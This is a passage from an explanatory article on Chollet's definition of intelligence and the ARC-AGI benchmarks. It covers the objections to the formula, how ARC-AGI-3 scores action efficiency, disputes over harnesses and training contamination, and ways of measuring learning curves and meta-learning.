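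P + E can fall below 1 for other learners. One that lacks 10 bits of a 1,000-bit solution can guess them at random, which gives a sum of 0.99, but it succeeds in only one run in 1,024, so its score is tiny. A learner can also reach the threshold with a different, longer program. Only information about *S* counts in P and E, so a system that succeeds this way may appear to have used very little information. With a P of 0.1, an E of 0.3 and a GD of 0.5, it would score 1.25, more than twice as much as the fast learner, only because its solution was not the shortest. This looks like a flaw in the definition, since using a roundabout method is not a sign of intelligence.

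### Computing the score

Nobody can calculate these quantities, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Gurevich (2024) adds in *On a measure of intelligence* that no computable function stays within any fixed distance of it.

He also objects that GD depends heavily on the programming language. Suppose *K*(*S* | *T*, *A*₀) is 1 bit and *K*(*S*) is 100 bits, so GD is 0.01. In another language, every program might need a million more bits, a constant that hardly matters for very long strings. GD would then be 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost exactly 1.

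The whole score is just as sensitive to the choice of language. If *K*(*S*) is 100 bits for the three systems in the table, the same change of language gives the fast learner a score of 10,000.5 and the preloaded system 10,000.1, so a fivefold gap almost disappears. This happens because the million extra bits cancel out of P and E, which depend on differences, but not out of GD. The lower limit on P + E also fails, because the constants are no longer small.

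Such a language is deliberately awkward, and Gurevich accepts that researchers could in principle choose one with little built-in information. He objects more broadly that Chollet proves no theorems with his formalism, so it is useful for motivating research but not as mathematics. That seems right for the score as a whole. No benchmark reports a value of GD / (P + E), although the three quantities are a useful list of what a tester should control.

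### The choice of tasks

The score also requires a scope and a value for every task in it. Suppose one system scores 0.5 on a spatial task and 0.1 on a social one, while a second scores 0.2 and 0.3. The first system leads 0.30 to 0.25 if both tasks have a value of 1. If the social task has a value of 3 instead, the second leads 0.55 to 0.40.

Chollet accepts this subjectivity and recommends a human scope. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that this makes the measure anthropocentric. Pfister and Jud describe a dilemma in choosing any scope. A learner that assumes more regularities is more efficient in worlds that have them, but fewer worlds do, and its assumptions are more likely to be wrong.

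*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a different concern about how researchers have applied the definition. They have tied it to one class of abstraction puzzle, so they may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. The objection is to the tests, not the formula, which allows any scope.

### Knowledge, age and speed

A system that can already do every task in the scope has a P of 1 and a GD of 0, so its score is zero. This is deliberate, because such a system has nothing to learn, but it makes the score a poor guide for a buyer. A hospital that could not tolerate mistakes during training would choose this system over one that learns quickly.

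Chen argues that learning efficiency fits the ordinary idea of intelligence badly, because studies show that children learn better than adults, so the definition would imply that human intelligence declines with age. Chollet's formula can indeed favour children, even when adults learn just as well. A child with the fast learner's values scores 0.5, while an adult who already knows 60 per cent of the solution cannot score above 0.4. Part of the child's advantage comes from knowing less, so comparing their scores is fair only on tasks that are equally new to both.

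Chen also points out that AI systems can memorise hundreds of thousands of items in a short time, which would make them far more intelligent than people. This objection applies to learning efficiency as Chen describes it, which is speed with unlimited data, but not to Chollet's formula, which measures information rather than time. If a test contains only items from the training data, the training solution already passes it, so GD is 0 and memorising the items scores 0.

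A more difficult problem is that learning curves can cross. Suppose one student reaches 90 per cent on a test after 10 hours of practice and 99 per cent after 40, while another takes 15 and 25 hours to reach the same scores. The first is more efficient at a threshold of 90 per cent and the second at 99. Chollet's formula can rank them once someone has chosen a threshold, but the definition doesn't specify which threshold to use.

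### Computation and earlier learning

The formula does not count computation. A system that tests billions of candidate programs for each puzzle gets the same score as one that finds the answer immediately, if both start with the same priors and receive the same information. Pfister and Jud make this criticism of OpenAI's o3, which did well on Chollet's puzzles at an estimated computing cost of $346,000. They attribute its success to trying large numbers of combinations of predefined operations.

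Chollet focused on information because he thought it was the most useful basis for research at the time. He suggested that others could add terms for the computation, time or energy a system uses, or for the risks it takes while gathering experience. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* prefers the AI researcher Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, which covers energy as well as data. Such a measure would give lower scores to systems that rely on brute force, but its results would also change whenever hardware became more efficient.

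In the formula, the learner starts every task from the same initial state, so the score does not measure how learning one task helps with the next. Someone who has learned Spanish, for example, usually finds Italian easier. If the two languages are separate tasks, the score does not include this benefit. If the learner starts Italian already knowing Spanish, that knowledge counts as a prior and tends to lower the score. An evaluator could treat the two languages as one long task, but would then have to decide in advance which experiences belong together.

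Human learners also benefit from evolution. The formula counts any knowledge of a task that a newborn's brain contains, but not the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced it. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* considers it an advantage that the definition accounts for skills that natural selection built into animals. For example, a spider that spins a complicated web by instinct gets no credit for learning to do it. But evolution also shaped how people learn, and the formula credits the learner for this.

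The same applies to a pretrained language model if measurement starts after pretraining. The knowledge it gained in pretraining then counts as priors, and any improvement in how it learns counts as intelligence. The calculation leaves out the amount of data and computation used in pretraining. If measurement starts before pretraining, all the relevant information in the training data counts as experience, and the score can be very different. The evaluator therefore also has to choose when measurement starts.

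### Core Knowledge

Chollet divides innate human priors into three kinds. The first covers the body and senses, including reflexes, and he considers it too specific to matter for AI. The second is general strategies for learning, such as looking for causes. He thinks a test should not control for these, because they are part of the intelligence it is supposed to measure. The third is knowledge about the world, which he thinks a test should control for.

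For a list of that knowledge he turned to Core Knowledge, a theory developed by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues. It holds that people are born with a few basic systems of knowledge or acquire them very early. Chollet's 2019 list has four parts:

- **Objects and elementary physics:** things hold together, persist when out of sight and affect one another by contact
- **Agents and goals:** some objects act on purpose
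- **Numbers:** counting, comparing and simple arithmetic with small quantities
- **Geometry and topology:** shapes, distances, symmetry, and being inside or outside something

ARC Prize gives the example of a test in written English, which would disadvantage people who do not know English and AI systems without extensive training on text. Tasks that need only Core Knowledge are meant to avoid this. They also make human priors explicit enough for a developer to build them into a machine.

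Pfister and Jud think the list is incomplete because it omits logical operations such as "and", "or" and "not", which some of Chollet's puzzles use. It is also unclear how far the list extends. Multiplication, which appears in some puzzles, could be included because it follows from addition, but the same reasoning would add division and even prime numbers.

The list of priors has since changed. The foundation's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists basic physics separately, including gravity, momentum and bouncing, and no longer lists numbers. It also excludes letters, digits, pictures of recognisable things and conventions such as green meaning "go". These changes show that test designers still have to decide what counts as shared human knowledge, though they do not refute the theory behind the list.

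### Conditions for a fair comparison

Chollet's practical advice does not depend on the uncomputable formula. He recommends that testers compare systems only over a scope of tasks that they share. Testers should also set a skill threshold and compare efficiency only among systems that reach it, because a system that still plays badly has achieved little, even if it learned from very few games. The systems should have similar priors, which the testers should describe explicitly.

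If two systems start with similar priors and receive similar experience on tasks they could not have prepared for, P, E and GD are roughly the same for both. Any difference in intelligence then appears as a difference in final skill, so a tester can compare the systems by an ordinary score as long as these conditions hold.

The condition on priors is the hardest to meet. Adults come to a test with decades of experience, including experience with puzzles and games, so they have far more than Core Knowledge. The tester has to hope that the extra knowledge doesn't help much. Language models have a different set of priors, which outsiders can't inspect. If a model fails where a person with much less relevant knowledge succeeds, the comparison is still informative, because the model had the advantage. But if the model succeeds, the tester can't tell whether it learned well or already knew enough.

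### Rival definitions and later versions

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, told Gurevich that Chollet does have a model but asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. Valiant doubts that any model fits the broad everyday idea of intelligence, and he has defined a narrower concept, which he calls educability. Gurevich thinks it is hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but he doubts that intelligence consists only of efficient learning.

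Chollet had anticipated some of this in 2019. He intended his definition as a goal for researchers to work towards, and did not present it as the only valid one. By that standard, it can succeed without matching everyday usage, but it has to lead to tests that reveal something other benchmarks miss.

Pfister and Jud kept Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence but proposed a broader definition, in which an agent is more intelligent the more efficiently it achieves diverse goals in diverse worlds with little knowledge. Their definition avoids the problems of Chollet's formula because they do not specify how to quantify efficiency or diversity, or how to weigh them against each other.

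ARC Prize now defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. This definition compares systems with people, whereas the 2019 formula gives a score without that comparison. *ARC-AGI-3* sets a stricter standard, under which a system must be able to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

The paper also replaces the formula, measuring efficiency by the number of actions a player needs. Its benchmark consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player also has to work out the objective. In the 2019 model, by contrast, the task supplies the scoring rule. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the definition leaves open whether performing tasks on request is enough.

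Program length is still used, but only to check whether the games are different enough. The designers ask whether one program can solve two games while being at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. If the separate programs have 1,000 lines each and a joint program needs 1,000 or fewer, the games are probably too similar. This check is a rough but usable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity because it compares programs that people have written.

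*ARC-AGI-3* presents action efficiency as a single measure of data, time, computation and risk. The measure covers data and risk reasonably well, since each action reveals something about the game and may end it. But it leaves out computation, because the rules don't count reasoning steps, tool calls or internal retries. A system that considers a million plans before each move gets the same score as a person who sees the right move immediately, if both make the same moves.

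## The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which ARC Prize has since renamed ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 definition of intelligence. Nobody can compute the formula in that definition, so the test relies on conditions for a fair comparison. Every puzzle should be new to the test-taker, require only Core Knowledge and come with very few examples, so that the share of puzzles solved can serve as the score. Most disputes over ARC-AGI-1 and its two successors are about whether those conditions still hold.

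### Puzzles on coloured grids

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, usually three or so, and then a single grid whose partner is missing. In one public puzzle, the first grid of each pair has green lines on a black background. The second is the same, except that every black area enclosed by green has turned yellow. The test-taker has to infer this rule from the pairs and use it to produce the missing grid, with every cell correct. People see colours, while a language model usually receives rows of digits, with 3 for green and 4 for yellow.

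According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a grid has at most 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours, and the test-taker gets two attempts. Every puzzle follows a different rule, so nobody should be able to prepare for a particular puzzle.

ARC Prize hides the puzzles it uses for scoring. ARC-AGI-2, the harder version it released in March 2025, has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private set by sending the puzzles to the developers' servers, so those puzzles could leak. It reserves the private set for its yearly contest.

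Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent, and between them they solved every puzzle. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize recruited more than 400 untrained people, gave each puzzle to between two and ten of them, and kept it only if at least two solved it. This shows that people can solve the puzzles without training, but not that a typical person can solve them all. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, people spend about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

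### From program search to reasoning models

The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by program search. Its software tried combinations of hand-written operations until one combination turned the first grid of every pair into the second, then applied it to the last grid. Program search remained the main approach for the next three years. Language models grew much larger in that time, but they did poorly without extra reasoning during the test, and ARC Prize says this was still true in March 2026.

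In 2024 contestants had more success with test-time training, in which a system adjusts its parameters on the example pairs before it answers. The best entry reached 53.5 per cent. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first commercial models to make real progress on the puzzles. Scores then fell again on ARC-AGI-2 because it combines several rules in one puzzle. The 2025 contest winner scored 24 per cent with a small 4-billion-parameter model, at $0.20 per puzzle.

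CompressARC, a model by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu from one of the prize-winning papers of 2025, has only 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. It starts from random values, trains on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes on one graphics card, and solves 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Its score is unusually easy to interpret under Chollet's definition because its priors are only what its designers built into the network and its experience is the one puzzle, conditions that no commercial model comes close to meeting.

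Both grid tests are now nearly saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams in the 2026 contest passed the 85 per cent needed for the grand prize on ARC-AGI-2. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent. According to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, the system used open-source AI and had no internet access.

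### Training on similar puzzles

Hiding the test puzzles stops a model from memorising the answers, but its developers can still train it on millions of similar puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how developers ask a model to invent puzzles and solve them, keep the solutions that a program confirms, train the model on the reasoning behind those solutions, and repeat. If the practice puzzles cover the possibilities densely enough, few hidden puzzles will differ much from them, and the model will have little left to learn during the test.

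ARC Prize believes this has happened to both grid tests, by accident or on purpose. Its main published evidence comes from testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colours, so the model could not have worked out from it which colours the digits stand for in ARC-AGI. In its reasoning, the model nevertheless wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are both correct.

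This is strong evidence that Gemini 3's training data included ARC puzzles, but weaker evidence that it included many of them. The public puzzles and their colour code had been on the web since 2019, and a model could learn the code from a few discussions of them. Chollet and colleagues think the exposure helps models solve the puzzles but say they cannot measure by how much. The winning team in the 2025 contest relied heavily on puzzles it had generated itself, which is some indirect evidence of this effect. A high score on the grid tests may therefore reflect a lot of practice as well as quick learning.

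### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours and can press one of up to five keys, undo the last move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, then plan how to reach the goal. Nothing changes until the player moves, so quick reactions don't help.

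Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later ones combine the rules the player has discovered so far. ARC Prize set up a small studio to make the games, and its software played each one at random to check that luck was not enough to win. Apart from the tutorials, a level passed this check only if random play won less than once in 10,000 tries.

There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. ARC Prize made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different rules, because the public and hidden puzzles in the grid tests were so alike that practice on one set carried over to the other.

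To calibrate the games, ARC Prize brought 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco, where they made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game once, without instructions. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they finished. ARC Prize excluded the sessions of a few people who rushed through many games with little effort.

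ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games is true in the sense that at least two people in ten finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the logs of the public games that the average human tester scored only 48 per cent.

### Relative Human Action Efficiency

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). An action is a move that the player submits to the game. Reasoning, running code and rehearsing moves internally do not count. The score for a completed level is

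level score = (baseline actions / player's actions)²

with a maximum of 115 per cent. The square makes wasted actions expensive:

| Actions compared with the baseline | Level score |
|---|---|
| Equal | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 44% |
| 2 times | 25% |
| 5 times | 4% |
| 10 times | 1% |

The last row does not apply to the official leaderboard, because ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline on a level. The model then scores zero for that level and all later ones.

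To set the baseline, ARC Prize takes the people who completed the level on their first visit to the game, ranks them by how few actions they used, and picks the upper median. If four or five people finished, that is the third-ranked player. When the test came out in March, The Decoder described the baseline as the second-best of ten players. The paper's revision of 20 April 2026 uses the upper median, which is easier to match. For example, if the second-best player needed 10 actions and the median player needed 15, a model that needed 30 actions would score 11 per cent against the second-best player and 25 per cent against the median player.

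The maximum of 115 per cent lets a player make up for slight inefficiency on another level, but stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. The paper's text gives 115 per cent as the highest level score, but its formula limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 132 per cent. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) applies the limit after squaring, which agrees with the text.

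Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Here is an invented model's result on a game with six levels:

| Level | Baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 115% | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 4 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 60 | stopped at 300 | 0% | 5 | 0 |
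| 6 | 80 | not reached | 0% | 6 | 0 |

The model gets 6.46 points out of 21, or 31 per cent. A second limit caps a game's score at the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/21, or 48 per cent. A model therefore cannot make up for unfinished levels by playing the early ones exceptionally well. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of all the game scores.

### From under 1 per cent to 100 per cent

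The best models scored below 1 per cent at launch. Claude Opus 4.6 got 0.50 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40, GPT-5.4 0.20 and Grok 4.20 0.10. In a preview contest the previous summer, the winning entry used a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen, and it scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games. The two sets of games were different, but the result suggests that even a simple learner could do better than a large model that failed to keep track of what it had tried.

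Scores then rose quickly. These are the main results on the semi-private games up to December 2026, with Faisal as the source for the last three models:

| Model | Reported in | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
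| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

The contest entries, which have to run offline on one graphics processor and finish all the games within nine hours, improved just as fast. The first interim prize went to a system that scored 1.21 per cent. In December the team Tufa Labs won with 72.56 per cent, only 1.40 points ahead of Chen's entry, though nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the table, partly because the contest uses the fully private games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also describes contest entries as purpose-built. Their makers had months to design systems for this kind of game, so the scores partly reflect the makers' skill.

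### The dispute over the harness

GPT-6 Astra's two September scores came from the same games: 62.7 per cent at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9 per cent at a lower setting. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 98.6 per cent at maximum effort, so the gap comes almost entirely from the harness, mainly from what the harness kept from one move to the next.

In the Standard harness, a model's visible reply, including any notes it wrote, carries over to the next move, but its hidden reasoning does not. According to OpenAI's description in July, the harness also discarded the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record holds at most about 42 frames. The Provider Adapter keeps the hidden reasoning and, when the record gets too long, replaces older material with a summary (compaction).

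In July, OpenAI argued that the Standard setup made its models work out each game again after every move. When it switched on the two settings, which it also uses in its own products, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI concluded that a benchmark score always measures a model together with its settings, and that testers should use the settings customers use.

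ARC Prize kept its harness minimal partly because a harness tailored to some games may not help with others. In early tests, one from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but the model still scored 0 on another. The harness's designers had built it around three public games, so the improvement was partly due to their work. ARC Prize also thinks that a general intelligence should not need special help with each new task, and that developers can be compared fairly only if they all use the same interface.

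Those objections apply less to the Provider Adapter. It keeps a model's reasoning and summarises long records, which are general features that any customer can use and contain no strategy for the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it, while the other harness compares models under equal conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

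The results at different effort settings support OpenAI's point about memory. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting, even with reasoning off. With the Standard harness, it scored 62.7 per cent at the maximum setting, 17.5 per cent at the low setting and 35.2 per cent with reasoning off. It may have scored higher with reasoning off than at the low setting because a model without hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

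Scores from the two harnesses are not comparable, but OpenAI's launch table listed Astra at 99.9 per cent beside GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8, with a footnote about the settings. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like figures as 62.7 and 7.8, which is still a large improvement. The choice of harness also affects the ranking. GPT-6 Astra's successor has a perfect score with the Provider Adapter, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points with the Standard harness.

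### Solvers that write programs

Some researchers give a model tools for turning its guesses about a game into a program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a harness in which the model writes a program that predicts what each action will do. The harness checks the program against every move so far. Once the predictions match, the model searches for a winning sequence inside the program, which takes no actions in the real game. It then plays the sequence there, and the harness stops it at the first wrong prediction so that the model can correct the program.

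On the public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7 per cent with its ordinary coding tools and 99.2 per cent with Schema. It finished all 183 levels with 57 per cent of the actions in the human baseline. To find out which parts mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the longest human baselines:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete harness | 72.9% |
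| Without checks against past moves | 62.3% |
| Without the planning tools | 59.2% |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without checks during play | 52.4% |

Stronger models may not need this help. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared a version that had to write and check a program with one that only had to keep a description in words. Both could run code. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum effort, the version with the description also completed every public level, taking 41 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline. The version with the checked program scored higher and completed every public level even at a lower effort setting. In his main experiments with two earlier models, using a better model or more effort often made more difference than the choice of version.

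Both studies used only the public games, and Rodionov warns that GPT-5.6 Sol came out after those games did. Scores can be much higher on the public games than on the hidden ones. Banwait's system scored about 60 per cent on the public games in a single run but 16.53 on the hidden contest set, although he calculated the two figures differently. TNW reports that with Nvidia's harness, Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level, but Banwait lists that result as self-reported and from the public games.

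### Perception and planning

Banwait argues that models fail mainly because they misperceive the grid. In October 2026 he gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of a public game in several forms. When it received the grid as digits, it took 200 to 300 actions, kept running into walls and never finished. It needed 12 to 24 actions when given a picture, and 12 when also given a description of the layout. When it could also run Python code, it needed 6, compared with about 10 for people.

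The differences are striking, but Banwait tried each form only once, with one model on one level. In a second experiment on a harder level, the model used up all its actions when it had only screenshots, and finished in 6 when he also told it what each object did. Banwait takes this as further evidence that the model could plan but not perceive. However, the player is supposed to discover what the objects do, so telling the model this gave it most of the rules. The experiment shows that the model could plan once it knew the rules, but not whether it had failed to see the objects or to work out their purpose.

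His full system includes a briefing, which is a written list of the objects in each frame and the relations between them. On the public games, the system scored 59.4 per cent with the briefing off and 63.5 per cent with it on, a much smaller gain than in the experiment on one level.

ARC Prize argues, by contrast, that perception does not limit frontier models. Its evidence is the game where the Duke harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent, although the model received the same frames in the same format with and without the harness. But the harness let the model analyse its past frames with code, which could have made up for poor perception.

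Other results show that perception is at most part of the explanation. The settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score affected what the model remembered, not how it saw the grid. In one of Zeng and colleagues' games, the model had a program that correctly predicted all 252 moves so far, so it had evidently understood what it saw. But without the planning tools, it took 233 actions to finish the next level, compared with 65 with the complete harness. A model can fail through poor perception, memory or planning, and an RHAE score alone does not show which.

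### Free computation

RHAE counts moves, not computation, so it suits tasks where acting is expensive or dangerous and computation costs little, such as laboratory experiments. It is much less suited to comparing overall efficiency.

ARC Prize reports the cost of each run separately. Running Astra on the 55 semi-private games cost $26,098 for its best Standard score and $18,817 for its best Provider Adapter score, or about $475 and $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 if they finished. In September 2026, people were therefore much cheaper, even though they used more actions. This gap may not last, because computing prices tend to fall.

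The human players also had less reason to save actions. They earned $5 for each game they finished within a 90-minute session, so the payment rewarded speed. Some restarted levels to improve their efficiency, but people in a hurry often press a key to see what happens when a few seconds' thought would have been enough. The players also had no scratch pad or code interpreter. A group that earned a bonus for every action saved would probably set a harder baseline.

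### Whether passing shows human-like learning

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need more exploration than people even in games the models finished. It found that frontier models tend either to misunderstand a game or, once they have understood the rules, to play about as efficiently as people.

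Astra's notes partly show how it does this. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, which controls moved them and what it planned to do next. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. The notes that ARC Prize published come from public games, which Astra could have seen in training. But the scores come from the semi-private games, whose solutions it is unlikely to have memorised, so they are good evidence that Astra can learn a new skill from little experience of the task.

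These results are weaker evidence that Astra learns as people do. Astra came out after the public games, so it could have been trained on them, and outsiders cannot check whether it was also trained on generated games of the same kind, as ARC Prize suspects happened with the grid puzzles. OpenAI says the two harness settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but this does not cover the training data. The private games have mostly different rules from the public ones, which makes training on particular games less useful, though training on exploring small grid worlds in general could still help.

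OpenAI wrote in its launch post that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, and quoted Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, as saying the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". TNW went further, writing that OpenAI had "declared the AGI era". ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

The foundation said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It also argues that the games cover only a small, well-defined part of what people can learn. Their rules are fixed, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every level has a definite goal, whereas real work is often open-ended. Both points fit ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which requires a system to acquire any skill a human can. No single benchmark could show that a system meets that definition.

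Chollet has proposed a different sign that AGI has arrived: people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize keeps looking for such tasks and plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, that test will require new ideas. If most people also find its tasks hard, it will not measure the gap between people and AI that Chollet described.

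## Measuring learning while it happens

ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a player needs to finish a level. The total combines the actions used to explore, work out the rules and carry out a plan. A learning curve shows more because it plots performance against practice, measured in examples, attempts, actions or hours. Researchers usually reduce the curve to a single number, and two reasonable choices of number can lead to different conclusions about which system learned better.

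### Five numbers from one curve

Suppose two systems each answer 20 questions of an unfamiliar kind and see the correct answer after each one. System A's chance of success rises in equal steps from 70 per cent on the first question to 80 per cent on the last, while System B's rises from 10 to 80 per cent.

| Measure | A | B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final success rate | 80% | 80% | Tie |
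| Question on which it first reaches 75% | 11th | 19th | A |
| Area under the curve, as an average success rate | 75% | 45% | A |
| Gain from first to last question | 10 points | 70 points | B |
| Regret, if 80% is the best anyone can do | 1 answer | 7 answers | A |

Regret is how much less reward a learner gets than the best possible strategy would. Here the best strategy gets 16 answers right on average, while A gets 15 and B gets 9.

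Each of these measures mixes learning capacity with something else. The final success rate doesn't account for where the systems started, and it depends on when the test stops. B was still improving by almost 4 points per question, so it might have been well ahead after 25 questions.

The area mostly reflects what A knew beforehand. If A had learned nothing and stayed at 70 per cent throughout, it would still have beaten B by 25 points. Regret has the same weakness and also requires the evaluator to know the best possible strategy. Regret is most useful when mistakes during learning have serious consequences, as they do for a system that learns to prescribe drugs.

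The number of examples a system needs to reach a threshold also depends on its prior knowledge and on the threshold chosen. System A already exceeds 60 per cent on its first question, so it appears to learn instantly if the threshold is 60 per cent.

Measuring learning by the gain in score favours systems that start with low scores. B may have scored 10 per cent at first only because it misunderstood the answer format, in which case seeing one corrected answer could account for most of its improvement. A started at 70 per cent, so it could not have gained more than 30 points however well it learned. Dividing each gain by the largest gain possible narrows the gap, to 33 per cent for A and 78 per cent for B, but this assumes that the last few points are as easy to gain as the first.

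The full curves allow a better comparison. Both systems rose from 70 to 80 per cent, but A needed the whole test to do so, while B needed about three questions. B therefore learned about seven times as fast over that range. Even this is not conclusive, because A may have been close to the limit of what it could learn.

### Controlling for what a system already knows

One remedy is to compare a system with itself. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system through a series of related problems twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem. The gain on a problem is the difference between the two scores. If the later problems happen to be easier, both scores rise and the difference doesn't. They then divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

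normalised gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that averages 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a normalised gain of 15/60, or 25 per cent.

Another remedy is to control the experience. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) does this for world models, which predict what will happen next in an environment. It counts how often a model has seen a particular game mechanic, then measures how accurately the model predicts that mechanic in new configurations, where memorisation alone will fail. World models usually learn from between 10,000 and 100 million interactions, far more than a player of a new game can collect.

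### The two loops of meta-learning

The meaning of a learning curve also depends on whether the system has been through meta-learning, which has two loops. In the inner loop, the system works on one task and improves as information arrives. In the outer loop, training repeats this over many tasks and adjusts the system's parameters so that the inner loop works better next time.

In 2019 Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind explained why this process can produce a nearly Bayes-optimal learner. A Bayes-optimal learner matches the best average performance possible for someone who knows how common each kind of task is and updates on the evidence using the rules of probability.

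For example, each task could be a coin, with the system giving the probability that the next toss will be heads. Half the training coins are fair and half have two heads. Of 16 coins, all 8 two-headed ones land heads on the first three tosses, and on average 1 of the 8 fair ones does too. After three heads, the coin is therefore two-headed in 8 cases out of 9, and the next toss is heads 17 times in 18, or about 94 per cent of the time. Training penalises predictions that differ from this frequency, so a system with enough capacity and training learns to predict about 94 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same figure, although nobody programmed the rule into the system.

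Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues, also at DeepMind, tested the theory in 2020. They meta-trained neural networks with memory on prediction and gambling tasks simple enough for the researchers to calculate the Bayes-optimal behaviour. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the optimal solutions.

The optimum applies only to the training distribution. Suppose the system is then given a coin that lands heads one time in ten. After the first tails, a predictor that is optimal for the original coins treats this coin as fair and predicts a 50 per cent chance of heads from then on, however many tails follow. Another predictor, trained on coins with every possible bias, would predict 14 per cent after seeing 2 heads in 20 tosses. But it would learn more slowly on the original coins, predicting only 80 per cent after three heads in a row.

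Neither predictor is the better learner in general. A learning score therefore depends on both the system and how much the test tasks differ from its training tasks. An evaluator who doesn't know the training tasks can't tell how much of a steep learning curve comes from a general ability to learn.

Two older tests also show that how quickly a system learns a new task depends on its earlier training. Omniglot, which contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, tests whether a learner can recognise a new character after seeing it once. In 2015, people choosing among 20 characters were wrong about 4.5 per cent of the time, and a program by Brenden Lake and colleagues was wrong 3.3 per cent of the time. Neural networks later passed 95 per cent accuracy on an easier version, after practising the same kind of problem thousands of times with other Omniglot characters. In 2023, DeepMind's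 Adaptive Agent learned new hand-designed tasks in a simulated 3D world within minutes, about as quickly as people, after training on a vast range of generated tasks in that world.

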